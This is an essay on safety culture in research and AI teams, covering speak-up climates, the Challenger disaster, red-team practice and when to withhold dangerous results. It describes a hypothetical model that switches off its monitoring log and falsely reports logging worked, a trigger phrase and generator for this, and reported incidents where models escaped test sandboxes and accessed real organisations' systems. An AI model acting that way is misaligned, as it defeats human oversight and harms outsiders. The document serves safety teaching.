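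In their survey, according to The Scientist, 51.7% of respondents admitted to breaking the rules of a research grant in the previous three years, 36.1% to ignoring minor laboratory safety rules, 27.5% to inadequate record keeping and 23.0% to cutting corners to finish a project.

Some scientists defended breaking rules they considered ridiculous, and De Vries agreed that this can be the more ethical choice. But newcomers mostly learn from colleagues which rules count as ridiculous. If an AI company has ten pointless approval forms, new staff will soon hear which forms everybody skips, and may assume they can skip the form for odd test results too. Dropping the pointless forms could do more for safety than another reminder to follow the rules.

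People also seem to behave worse when they feel unfairly treated. Researchers distinguish distributive justice (whether people get the rewards they deserve) from procedural justice (whether decisions are made fairly). In *Scientists' perceptions of organizational justice and self-reported misbehaviors*, Martinson and colleagues found that scientists who saw violations of either kind admitted to more misbehaviour. Their later study, *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity*, drew on a survey sent to 5,000 randomly chosen faculty members at 50 leading American research universities in 2006 and 2007. Respondents who considered their workplace fair reported better conduct.

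The link between perceived unfairness and misbehaviour may run in either direction, since people who have cut corners have a reason to think the system is rigged. But if unfairness does lead to misbehaviour, it can do so even among people who weren't treated unfairly themselves. *Observed Workplace Incivility toward Women, Perceptions of Interpersonal Injustice* notes that employees look at how their co-workers are treated to work out what counts as fair. When an AI team promotes someone who skipped the tests and shipped early, everyone else sees that skipping tests can be rewarded.

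### Surveys of the research climate

Martinson and others developed the Survey of Organizational Research Climate to measure how researchers see their work environment. People answer its 28 main questions on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). According to *Perceptions of Research Integrity Climate in Hungarian Universities*, they can also answer that they have no basis for judging, which matters for newcomers.

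Two of its seven scales concern whether the institution as a whole offers useful training, policies and people to consult, and whether its ethics committees treat researchers fairly. The other five concern the department's integrity norms, how well the department introduces junior researchers to them, relations with supervisors, whether the department expects a reasonable amount of output, and conditions that make integrity harder, such as competition.

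Crain, Martinson and Thrush (2013), in *Relationships Between the Survey of Organizational Research Climate and Self-Reported Research Practices*, found that American faculty members and postdoctoral fellows who rated their research climate more highly reported more good practices and fewer bad ones. The same people rated the climate and described their own conduct, so a general tendency to be cheerful or guarded could produce part of the link. Ratings that colleagues shared are less open to this problem, and they predicted conduct about as well as individual differences did.

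Junior and senior staff may perceive the same team's climate differently. In *Perceptions of research integrity climate differ between academic ranks and disciplinary fields*, a survey in Amsterdam, junior researchers rated the research integrity climate lower than associate and full professors did. The head of an AI team should therefore be wary of relying on their own impressions or on a team-wide average.

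Leaders who receive the results may not act on them. In *Main outcomes of an RCT to pilot test reporting and feedback*, Martinson, Mohr and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 41 US Veterans Health Administration facilities in a trial of telephone feedback to research leaders. An AI company with many teams could use the same design, but it would need to rewrite some questions, since an academic survey about research integrity doesn't cover releases or dangerous capabilities.

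### Why better teams can report more errors

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises a 1996 paper by Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard. She found more detected drug errors in hospital units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, although she had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. Trained investigators studied eight units over six months, using patient charts, visits and confidential reports, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. In a staff survey, 159 of 289 people rated their unit and its nurse manager. The correlation between coaching ratings and detected errors was 0.74, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

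Edmondson's explanation is that staff in the better units were more willing to reveal errors. The number of detected errors is the number made multiplied by the share discovered. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and 80% are discovered, while another makes 40 and 10% are discovered. The first unit then has 16 errors on record and the second has 4, so the safer unit appears to make four times as many errors.

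Other results support this reading. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79. Errors that also showed up in patient charts were harder for staff to keep quiet about, and their correlation with coaching was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, visited the units and ranked them by openness. The ranking matched the error rates closely, with one unit out of place. Edmondson also checked whether the well-led units simply had sicker patients, and the result held.

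With only eight units, however, one unusual unit could shift the correlations substantially. Edmondson also accepts that the data can't show whether open units made fewer actual errors. Later findings are mixed, with only five of nine studies in the review *Psychological safety and patient safety* reporting a significant link between the two.

The units' openness was an early example of what Edmondson later called team psychological safety, the shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question. It varied between units of the same hospital. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine in *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) that it is a property of small groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depends heavily on their leaders. An AI company with an excellent policy could therefore still have very different norms on two neighboring teams.

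In a speak-up climate, people feel safe speaking up and believe that it is worthwhile. *Speaking Up and Taking Action* notes that many good ideas from hospital staff are never implemented because managers reject them. If colleagues listen kindly to a newcomer's concerns but never act on them, the newcomer may stop raising them, even if they never felt afraid.

For the same reasons, a manager can't judge an AI team by its number of safety reports alone. The number depends on how many problems occur and how safe people feel reporting them. *"Just" Speaking Up Requires Increasing Psychological Safety* (Silva, Henricksen and colleagues, 2025) describes an American children's hospital where event reporting and engagement with safety culture both declined between 2020 and 2022. The hospital treated the fall in reports as a warning and responded by teaching new employees and leaders about psychological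 safety. An AI company could compare its reports with problems it finds by other means, such as reading a random sample of test logs, much as the investigators used patient charts.

### How a warning becomes normal

Even an open team can get used to danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The cause was a failed joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint against hot gas, and the designers had not expected the gas to damage them. Vaughan traced how engineers and managers came to accept the damage through a sequence that they repeated over several years:

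1. They saw a sign of danger. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eaten into an O-ring.
2. They officially recognised that the joint was riskier than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence. Tests and calculations indicated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and there was a second ring behind it.
4. They formally accepted the risk.
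5. They launched again. The shuttle came back safely, which made the same damage easier to accept next time.

The damage then got worse in small steps. In January 1985, after a cold night, gas got past a first ring. On a flight that April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the ring behind it. Each time, the team compared the new damage with the damage it had already accepted, and it stopped discussing the original expectation of no damage.

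On the evening before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged them to prove that cold was the problem. The engineers' evidence looked inconclusive because rings had also been damaged on warm days, and they had left out the flights without damage. Thiokol's managers then overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later included those flights, which showed that the engineers had been right. All four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

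Vaughan argues that the managers mostly followed NASA's own procedures and did not knowingly gamble with lives. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed the launch, put far more blame on the managers who overruled them. The two accounts are partly compatible, since years of accepting damage could have made it easier for managers under pressure to demand proof of danger instead of proof of safety. But Vaughan was writing after the disaster. Engineers routinely accept minor anomalies, usually with good reason, and the cases in which they are right rarely get written about.

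The newcomer's team may be partway through the same sequence. Somebody probably investigated the first odd run, blamed the test and let the release go ahead. Nothing bad followed, so the team came to say that the test "always" gives a few odd runs. The team could guard against this by writing down why it accepts an anomaly, what result would change its mind and when it will look again. The newcomer can also learn from the engineers' charts by comparing the bad runs with the several hundred normal ones before the release meeting.

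### Deadlines and status inside AI companies

There is much less evidence from AI companies, and most of it comes from interviews. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) drew on eight people familiar with the company's testing, who said that staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to test new models, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Testing may have become both shorter and more efficient, but testers with only a few days will still learn from their team which odd results it considers worth a delay.

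People inside may take pride in the same pace. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that a small team built and launched the coding tool Codex in seven weeks. French-Owen described a company where people acted on good ideas without waiting for permission, and leaders rose by having such ideas and carrying them out. French-Owen also thought OpenAI took safety more seriously than outsiders assumed, with most of the effort going into practical risks such as abuse and self-harm. This is one person's view of one part of the company. Still, if people gain status by getting things done, a newcomer who wants to slow something down starts at a disadvantage, even among colleagues who care about safety.

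Colleagues may also be talking to each other less. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Many now asked its model, Claude, questions they would once have asked a colleague, and one senior employee regretted that junior people came by less often. A newcomer who asks Claude about the odd logs may well get a better technical answer than a colleague would give. But nobody else on the team hears about the logs, and the newcomer doesn't find out how colleagues react to such news.

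Earlier studies concerned staff whom technology companies had hired to work on ethics. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, found these employees caught between outside criticism and their companies' usual ways of thinking, including the belief that talented engineers can solve ethical problems themselves. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that product launches took priority over ethics work, ethical progress was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. Individuals who raised problems therefore took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

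Ordinary engineers had similar difficulties. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. Even those in fairly strong positions often felt unable to get their concerns resolved. Most of these concerns were about matters such as privacy and military uses. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to take part. Safety researchers at a leading AI company may well have more influence, because the company decides on releases partly by testing its models. But in both these studies and the laboratory inspections, what happened to a warning depended partly on the standing of the person who gave it.

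### Routines and how they wear out

A team leader can't order people to feel safe but can change what the team does every week. Four routines are often suggested. There is no good evidence from AI teams for any of them, so the case for each rests on evidence from other workplaces.

#### Blameless reviews

In a blameless review, a team reconstructs how something went wrong and why people's actions made sense to them at the time, without looking for someone to punish. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. This large effect was on how well people did their tasks, not on whether they reported problems. A team can avoid blame and still hold people accountable. *The Limbic Brain, Moral Distress and Ethical Decision‐Making in Nursing Practice*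 describes a "just culture" in hospitals, where staff are accountable for their choices but not for outcomes they didn't intend.

Such reviews lose their value when the team writes a tidy document and never makes the changes described in it. Participants can also become too polite to mention that a senior manager set an impossible deadline. Reviewing near misses helps, because people have less to defend when nothing terrible happened. The newcomer's logs would be worth reviewing even if the test turns out to be faulty.

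#### A standing agenda item

A team can set aside five minutes of each weekly meeting for odd results. The closest evidence comes from surgery, where teams pause before and after an operation to go through a checklist together. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced one. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no significant drop in deaths after 101 hospitals adopted checklists. Neither study had a randomised control group. One plausible explanation for the difference is that some hospitals filled in the checklist without discussing it.

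Safety can become a formality in an AI team's meetings, with the leader asking "Any safety concerns? No? Good" and moving on. Huising and Silbey report that the coordinators at Eastern held weekly meetings with no agenda and that these stayed useful for several years, probably because everyone arrived with a problem they needed to solve. An AI team leader could copy this by asking one person each week to bring a result they can't explain, however harmless it looks.

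#### A named safety lead

When one person is named, the newcomer knows who to take the logs to. Eastern's coordinators show that such a person can be effective but also isolated. Department heads mostly ignored them unless there was an accident or a persistent violation, and they lost face whenever they couldn't answer a scientist's question. Huising and Silbey list three conditions that helped them succeed: outside pressure, unscheduled time to investigate, and managers who didn't control every detail of their work. An engineer who gets the title on top of a full workload has no unscheduled time to investigate.

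The larger danger is that everyone else stops paying attention to safety. Laboratories whose heads delegated safety had more violations, even though someone was assigned to it. A team might rotate the role every few months so that more people learn it, although it would lose experience and contacts if the role changed hands often.

#### Senior staff who admit errors

In Edmondson's more open units, nurse managers talked about their own mistakes. *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (Coutifaris and Grant, 2022) tested a similar practice in a field experiment that randomly assigned some leaders to tell their teams about criticism they had received, and others to ask their teams for feedback. A year later, psychological safety was higher in the teams whose leaders had shared criticism, while asking for feedback had made no lasting difference. The researchers learned in later interviews that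 leaders who asked for feedback had sometimes become defensive or failed to act on it.

This is the best evidence for any of the four routines, and the routine requires almost no resources, but it is easy to fake. Edmondson warned in Harvard Magazine that an insincere invitation to speak up can silence people more effectively than open authoritarianism. A team leader who tells a well-rehearsed story about a mistake from ten years ago takes no risk. The leader would be more convincing if they said at the next meeting, "I signed off on this test last month without reading the logs", and then asked the newcomer to put the odd runs on the screen.

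## Teaching people to red-team

The newcomer found the logging problem by accident in a routine test, but red-teamers look for such problems on purpose. One might spend the next few days trying to get the model to switch off the tool again, to learn when this happens and how much harm it could do.

Someone can easily be skilled at finding faults without holding the safety norm, which is that looking for faults is part of the job, that people report what they find, and that they stop a test if it puts others at risk. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave in the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They included a security tester, an artist and someone who did the inventory at a cannabis farm, and they used at least 25 names for what they were doing. Formal red teams for language models barely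 existed, and many of these people learned by adapting examples others had posted online.

Curiosity and fun were common motives, and the group had its own norms, such as crediting whoever thought of an idea first. But nobody was relying on their results, and they could stop when they got bored. A company needs people who keep looking when it is no longer fun and who report faults their colleagues would rather not hear about. It may also need to teach more of the skill than these interviews suggest, because testing a model that works alone for hours takes more engineering than typing into a chat window.

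### From test plan to repair

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest published accounts of how a company red team works. It describes a team that Microsoft set up in 2018 and that had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024.

#### Scoping

The Microsoft team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to how it could happen. It asks what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model could help someone write stories or summarise patient records, and a mistake in a patient summary could do far more damage. Starting with the harm, rather than with a clever trick as a newcomer might, makes the findings more likely to matter to somebody.

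The next step is to write a threat model, a short description of what could go wrong and how. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses six headings for this. The newcomer's odd result might look like this under those headings:

| Heading | Example |
|---|---|
| AI system | A model that maintains a company's software |
| Privileges | It can run commands and change the settings of monitoring tools |
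| People involved | An engineer with no bad intentions who gives it a long task |
| Vulnerability | It sometimes switches off logging and reports that logging worked |
| Possible harm | Engineers miss a serious failure because they trust an incomplete log |
| Possible defence | A second log that the model cannot change |

The engineer in this example means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that most safety research assumes a malicious user, but they think it is probably worse when a model produces harmful content for someone who never asked for it.

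#### Joint sessions

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red-teaming. More than half had less than a year's experience, so the study is a good source on how beginners work. One tester described reading about new threats, meeting colleagues to design a test plan, setting up and running the test, and writing a report for the departments concerned. Another's team met every day to decide who would test which part of the product. A third suggested a new way to produce test material, and the whole team adopted it.

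Newcomers can learn things in these sessions that a test plan leaves out, such as how long an experienced colleague keeps trying after 20 failures and whether that colleague stops when something unexpected happens.

#### Writing up a finding

A report should include the exact steps that produced a fault so that the people fixing it can reproduce it. It should also give the number of attempts, because a model can respond differently to the same request. Suppose a model switches off the logging tool in 1% of runs. The chance of seeing this at least once in 50 runs is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Fifty reruns without the fault are therefore weak evidence that it is absent. It would take about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

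#### Handing it over

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them, so testers don't have to defend their own repairs. But this division works only if the product team acts on the report, so someone should test the system again after the repair. Microsoft did this with its Phi-3 models, alternating between attacks and repairs over several rounds.

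At several of the organisations that Ren and colleagues studied, the same people looked for faults and proposed fixes. This is quicker, but familiarity can narrow the search. One participant said that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults in predictable places. Newcomers don't yet have these habits, which is a good reason to let them try their own ideas before showing them how the team usually tests.

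### What testers write down and what they learn from each other

Teams can write down their test plans, their severity scale, and the rules on who may hear about a finding. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, ordinary security flaws are usually easy to reproduce and rate for severity, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply to a distressed user is harmful. Microsoft has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such cases, with examples of acceptable and risky replies and a list of possible harms by severity.

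Many other decisions are never written down. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of test prompts. Their professional background influenced whether they saw the work as open-ended exploration or as sorting a model's answers into categories. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that testers rarely document such choices. Two newcomers at the same company could therefore read the same test plan but learn different ideas of what is worth reporting, depending on which colleagues they sit beside.

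Some of the skill is also tacit, so Inie and colleagues asked participants to attack a model live on screen during the interview.

Computer security has had longer than AI research to work out how to train testers, and it uses both certificates and apprenticeships. Candidates for the OSCP, a well-known certificate, have about a day to break into a set of practice machines and another day to write a professional report. The exam tests the skill and part of the norm, since candidates who break into the machines but can't explain how will fail. It doesn't test whether they would interrupt a senior colleague's test, which an apprentice has more chance to see someone do. Nobody seems to have compared how the two routes affect whether testers later report what they find.

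AI teams may have borrowed too little from this older field. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) drew on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events, and found that most exercises have four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to make it misbehave, and analyse the results. People who had red-teamed in other fields often felt that this approach overlooked what those fields had learned. Military and security red teams also examine the organisation around a system, including routines that everyone takes for granted. In the newcomer's team, such testers would probably also ask why people had stopped investigating the odd runs.

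### When red-teaming becomes display

A company can say that it "extensively red-teamed" a model whether two people tried it for an afternoon or 50 people worked on it for months. Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed research and recent industry cases in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found that the purpose of red-teaming was often vague. Teams also differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what they did with the results. They accept that companies may red-team effectively in private, but argue that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little to protect people.

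The interviews in China show how this can happen inside a company. Eleven participants said red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. An outside expert on a government project received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive keywords and checked whether the system would repeat them. An engineer at an online shop said "we'll aim to be the second least" compliant company in the industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

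These accounts come from a small group, and Ren and colleagues found some participants through others, so the accounts can't show how common such pressure is. But the incentive to find little just before a release exists in any company with a deadline. A newcomer who gets such a hint in the first month learns that the team wants the test done but may not want it to find problems.

Feffer and Sinha offer a bank of questions to guide future exercises, which would make it harder to leave the purpose vague. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that teams describe their findings in a common format so that others can compare them, but warn that fixed frameworks are often too restrictive. Red-teaming is useful partly because testers can find kinds of harm that no benchmark yet measures. A standard that specified every test in advance could limit them to checking for harms already known.

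Without fixing the methods before testing starts, a team could write down what kind of result would delay the release, who will decide, and when the testers will get an answer. Outsiders could then check whether the company kept to these commitments, even if they never saw the attacks. If a team can't name any result that would change its plans, it is probably testing only to look careful.

### Looking after the testers

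Some red-teamers spend their days getting models to produce violent, sexual or racist material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares them with content moderators, who review disturbing posts that other people have put on social media. Red-teamers instead have to play the part of someone who wants such material and help to create it, and some have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

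Knowing that the other party is a machine may not fully protect red-teamers from stress. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual person, although they knew that nobody was being hurt. The signs were weaker but still present when they communicated with the virtual person only by text. This is indirect evidence about red-teaming, and the strain isn't universal, since red-teamers in an earlier Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

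Ren and colleagues found that the work often fell to people with little power to object. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted entirely of part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually gave the testing of AI-generated pornography to women, after men had complained about it or left. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) also notes that employees may not be able to refuse a request to red-team. Someone who can't turn down disturbing material is unlikely to feel free to halt a test.

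Microsoft says red teams need mental health resources and procedures that let testers step away when necessary. OpenAI's guidance on outside red-teamers mentions mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Pendse and colleagues also look for ideas in professions with similar demands, including acting, therapy and war photography. A team could borrow actors' routines for stepping out of a role, for instance by ending each session with a short conversation about something else. These measures help less when testers are contractors without health benefits, or when confidentiality rules stop them from talking about their work at home.

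Nobody seems to have tested which kinds of support work best for red-teamers. Before the first session, a team could at least tell newcomers what they will see and let them decline without giving a reason or harming their prospects.

### When a test harms outsiders

In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that their safety tests had harmed outsiders. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records.

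Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations on three occasions. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

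Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified the three incidents by the next day, contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed. The incident dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

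#### Checking the conditions

The instructions recorded what someone believed about the test, but nobody had verified it. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, monitored the tests live or read the logs more carefully. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to step in.

The newcomer can apply the same lesson to the logging test by replacing the model with a simple script that never touches the logging tool and running the test again. If the log still has gaps, the tool or the test is faulty. If several hundred runs produce no gaps, the colleague's explanation becomes much harder to believe.

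Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones, while it introduced several changes:

- Testers verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated.
- They confirm that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area.
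- The instructions state what the model may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" remains a clear instruction even if someone has left a connection open.
- A monitor watches each run, and ends it and alerts a person if the model goes beyond those limits.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to the same practices. These practices are specific enough for an outsider to check whether a team followed them, unlike a promise to test responsibly. So far, the evidence that they work comes from Anthropic itself. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to records and to employees who may share confidential information.

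Written limits also matter when testers deliberately give a model internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in tests that led to a separate incident, which it disclosed in August. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told the AI agents what they were not allowed to do online. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. AISI declared an incident and ended the tests when it detected this activity.

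#### Who is responsible

Irregular provided the environment, Anthropic commissioned the tests and the models took the harmful actions, so each company could have blamed someone else. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless review. This approach makes sense when several organisations run a test together, because each can fix what it controls without waiting to settle who was at fault. It also suggests that a team should make one person responsible for confirming the test conditions and let anyone present stop the run.

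A blameless review still has to identify the cause correctly. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, largely because the models had written that they thought the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic said it had been in a hurry to disclose and should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote. The hurry was reasonable because the affected organisations needed to know quickly, but a red-teamer's report should separate what the model did from the tester's theory of why.

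Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a stunt to show off the new models' power. Anthropic did use its first account to compare itself favourably with OpenAI. But it had also missed an incident and had to withdraw an explanation, neither of which is obviously good publicity.

The disclosures also show one organisation's example spreading to others. Anthropic looked because OpenAI had gone public, and it urged other developers to do the same. By the end of August, METR (2026) had made an initial scan of its own tests and reported no evidence that any agent had hacked an outside party.

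Anthropic's August account includes a smaller failure that is closer to the newcomer's situation. Automated monitors flagged faults in some of the company's training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use for longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. If the newcomer's team writes down why it accepts odd results, a second person could check a few of those reasons each month.

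## Teaching people when to hold back a result

A team that understands a fault usually wants to publish it. Suppose the newcomer's reruns showed that the logging problem was real, and the red team then found a phrase that triggers it. The model switches off its monitoring tool in 60% of runs when the phrase is in its instructions, compared with 1% when it isn't. The phrase also works on models from two other companies, and the team has written a program that finds similar phrases for almost any model. A conference deadline is three weeks away, and this would be the newcomer's first paper at the company.

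Researchers who come from universities have usually learned to share everything they find, the norm Merton called communism, so they have to learn to hold back results as an exception. They can't learn much from a rule about when to do this, because most papers should be published in full and the dangerous ones rarely look alike.

### Deciding about one paper

The danger of the paper depends on how much it would add to what people can already do. Someone who has broken into a company's systems could use the phrase to make its AI agents work without leaving a record. A skilled attacker might find such a phrase in a few weeks without the paper, but anyone could copy it from the paper in a minute. The program is even more dangerous because developers can train a model to ignore one phrase, but the program keeps producing new ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*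 (2025) similarly treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as a shared interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

Withholding has drawbacks too. The two other companies can't repair a fault they haven't heard of, their customers go on trusting incomplete logs, and outside scientists can't check the 60% figure. The newcomer would also lose out, because researchers who delay or drop a paper lose reputation and follow-up work, as *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) points out.

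The authors gain from publishing their paper, and the product's managers gain if nobody hears about the fault, so both are poor judges of whether to hold back the result. A reviewer from another team who understands computer security would have less at stake, and could give the authors a written reason and a date for the decision.

A team that holds back a result can't stop another team from publishing it. Suppose five teams find the phrase independently, full publication would be a mistake, and each team has a 20% chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Real teams read the same papers and talk to each other, so their mistakes overlap and the true figure is probably lower. But the least cautious team can still publish what the others hold back, so restraint works much better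 as a norm across a field than as one team's own rule.

The team has several options between releasing everything and releasing nothing:

| Option | What the team would release | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full release now | The paper, the phrase and the program | Nobody can take it back |
| Delay | Everything, once the other companies have had 90 days to repair their models | The phrase may leak, or the repairs may fail |
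| Trimmed paper | The fault, how often it occurs and how to detect it | Outsiders can't fully check the result |
| Controlled access | The trimmed paper, with the program for researchers who apply and accept conditions | Someone has to judge the applications |
| No publication | A private report to the companies affected | Other developers may build the same fault into new models |

The team can combine these options. It might warn the two companies today, submit the trimmed paper in three weeks, add the phrase once the repairs work, and give the program only to researchers it has checked. The newcomer would still get a publication, though perhaps a less celebrated one.

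### Earlier attempts at restraint

Biologists faced similar decisions decades before AI researchers did. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger and to put off the riskiest experiments. They restricted experiments more than publication, and they had the advantage of a field small enough for most of its leaders to meet in one place.

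The bird flu dispute was about publication itself. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Opponents replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for, and nobody had a system for giving the details only to them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after the teams revised their papers, and both came out that year. When the board first gave its advice, the experiments were over and Fouchier had already described the results at a conference. The newcomer's team would have had an easier decision if it had discussed publication before writing the program.

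In AI, the best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company cited possible malicious uses, published its paper with a smaller version of the model, and released the full model eight months later. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse in the meantime. That could mean the caution was unnecessary or that it worked, and the case doesn't show which. But a staged release does let a company stop if an early stage goes badly.

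### What happened when a conference required reflection

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, then ran something close to an experiment on whether a formal requirement can create a norm. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, some with only the words "Not applicable", which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25% in theory and 1% in research on the social aspects of machine learning. The paper introducing OpenAI's GPT-3 had a 4,337-word statement, and some of its authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

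Authors tended to emphasise benefits. Words similar to "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and words similar to "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can praise a medical use without using any such word. But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 statements closely and also found that some authors left out negative consequences altogether.

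Both teams cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Many treated it with "nonchalance" or saw it as a "burden". Still, 16% had asked for outside help, and some supporters of the requirement said the thinking was the most valuable part.

Later interviews suggest that the habit did not take hold. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies. Sixteen said they only started thinking about an impact statement close to the deadline. One said that industry researchers treat the requirements as mere checklists because the community has no norm of taking the consequences of its work seriously. *That's important, but* (2023) reports interviews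 with 20 computer scientists at North American universities. All 20 thought researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but none did so unless made to. One said that most reviewers ignore the statements when deciding whether to accept a paper.

NeurIPS got nine in ten authors to write a statement, but there is little sign that doing so changed how they planned their research. The trial was hardly fair, though, because it lasted only a year, the guidance was thin, and the organisers had promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement. A statement written at the deadline also comes too late to affect most decisions about what to release.

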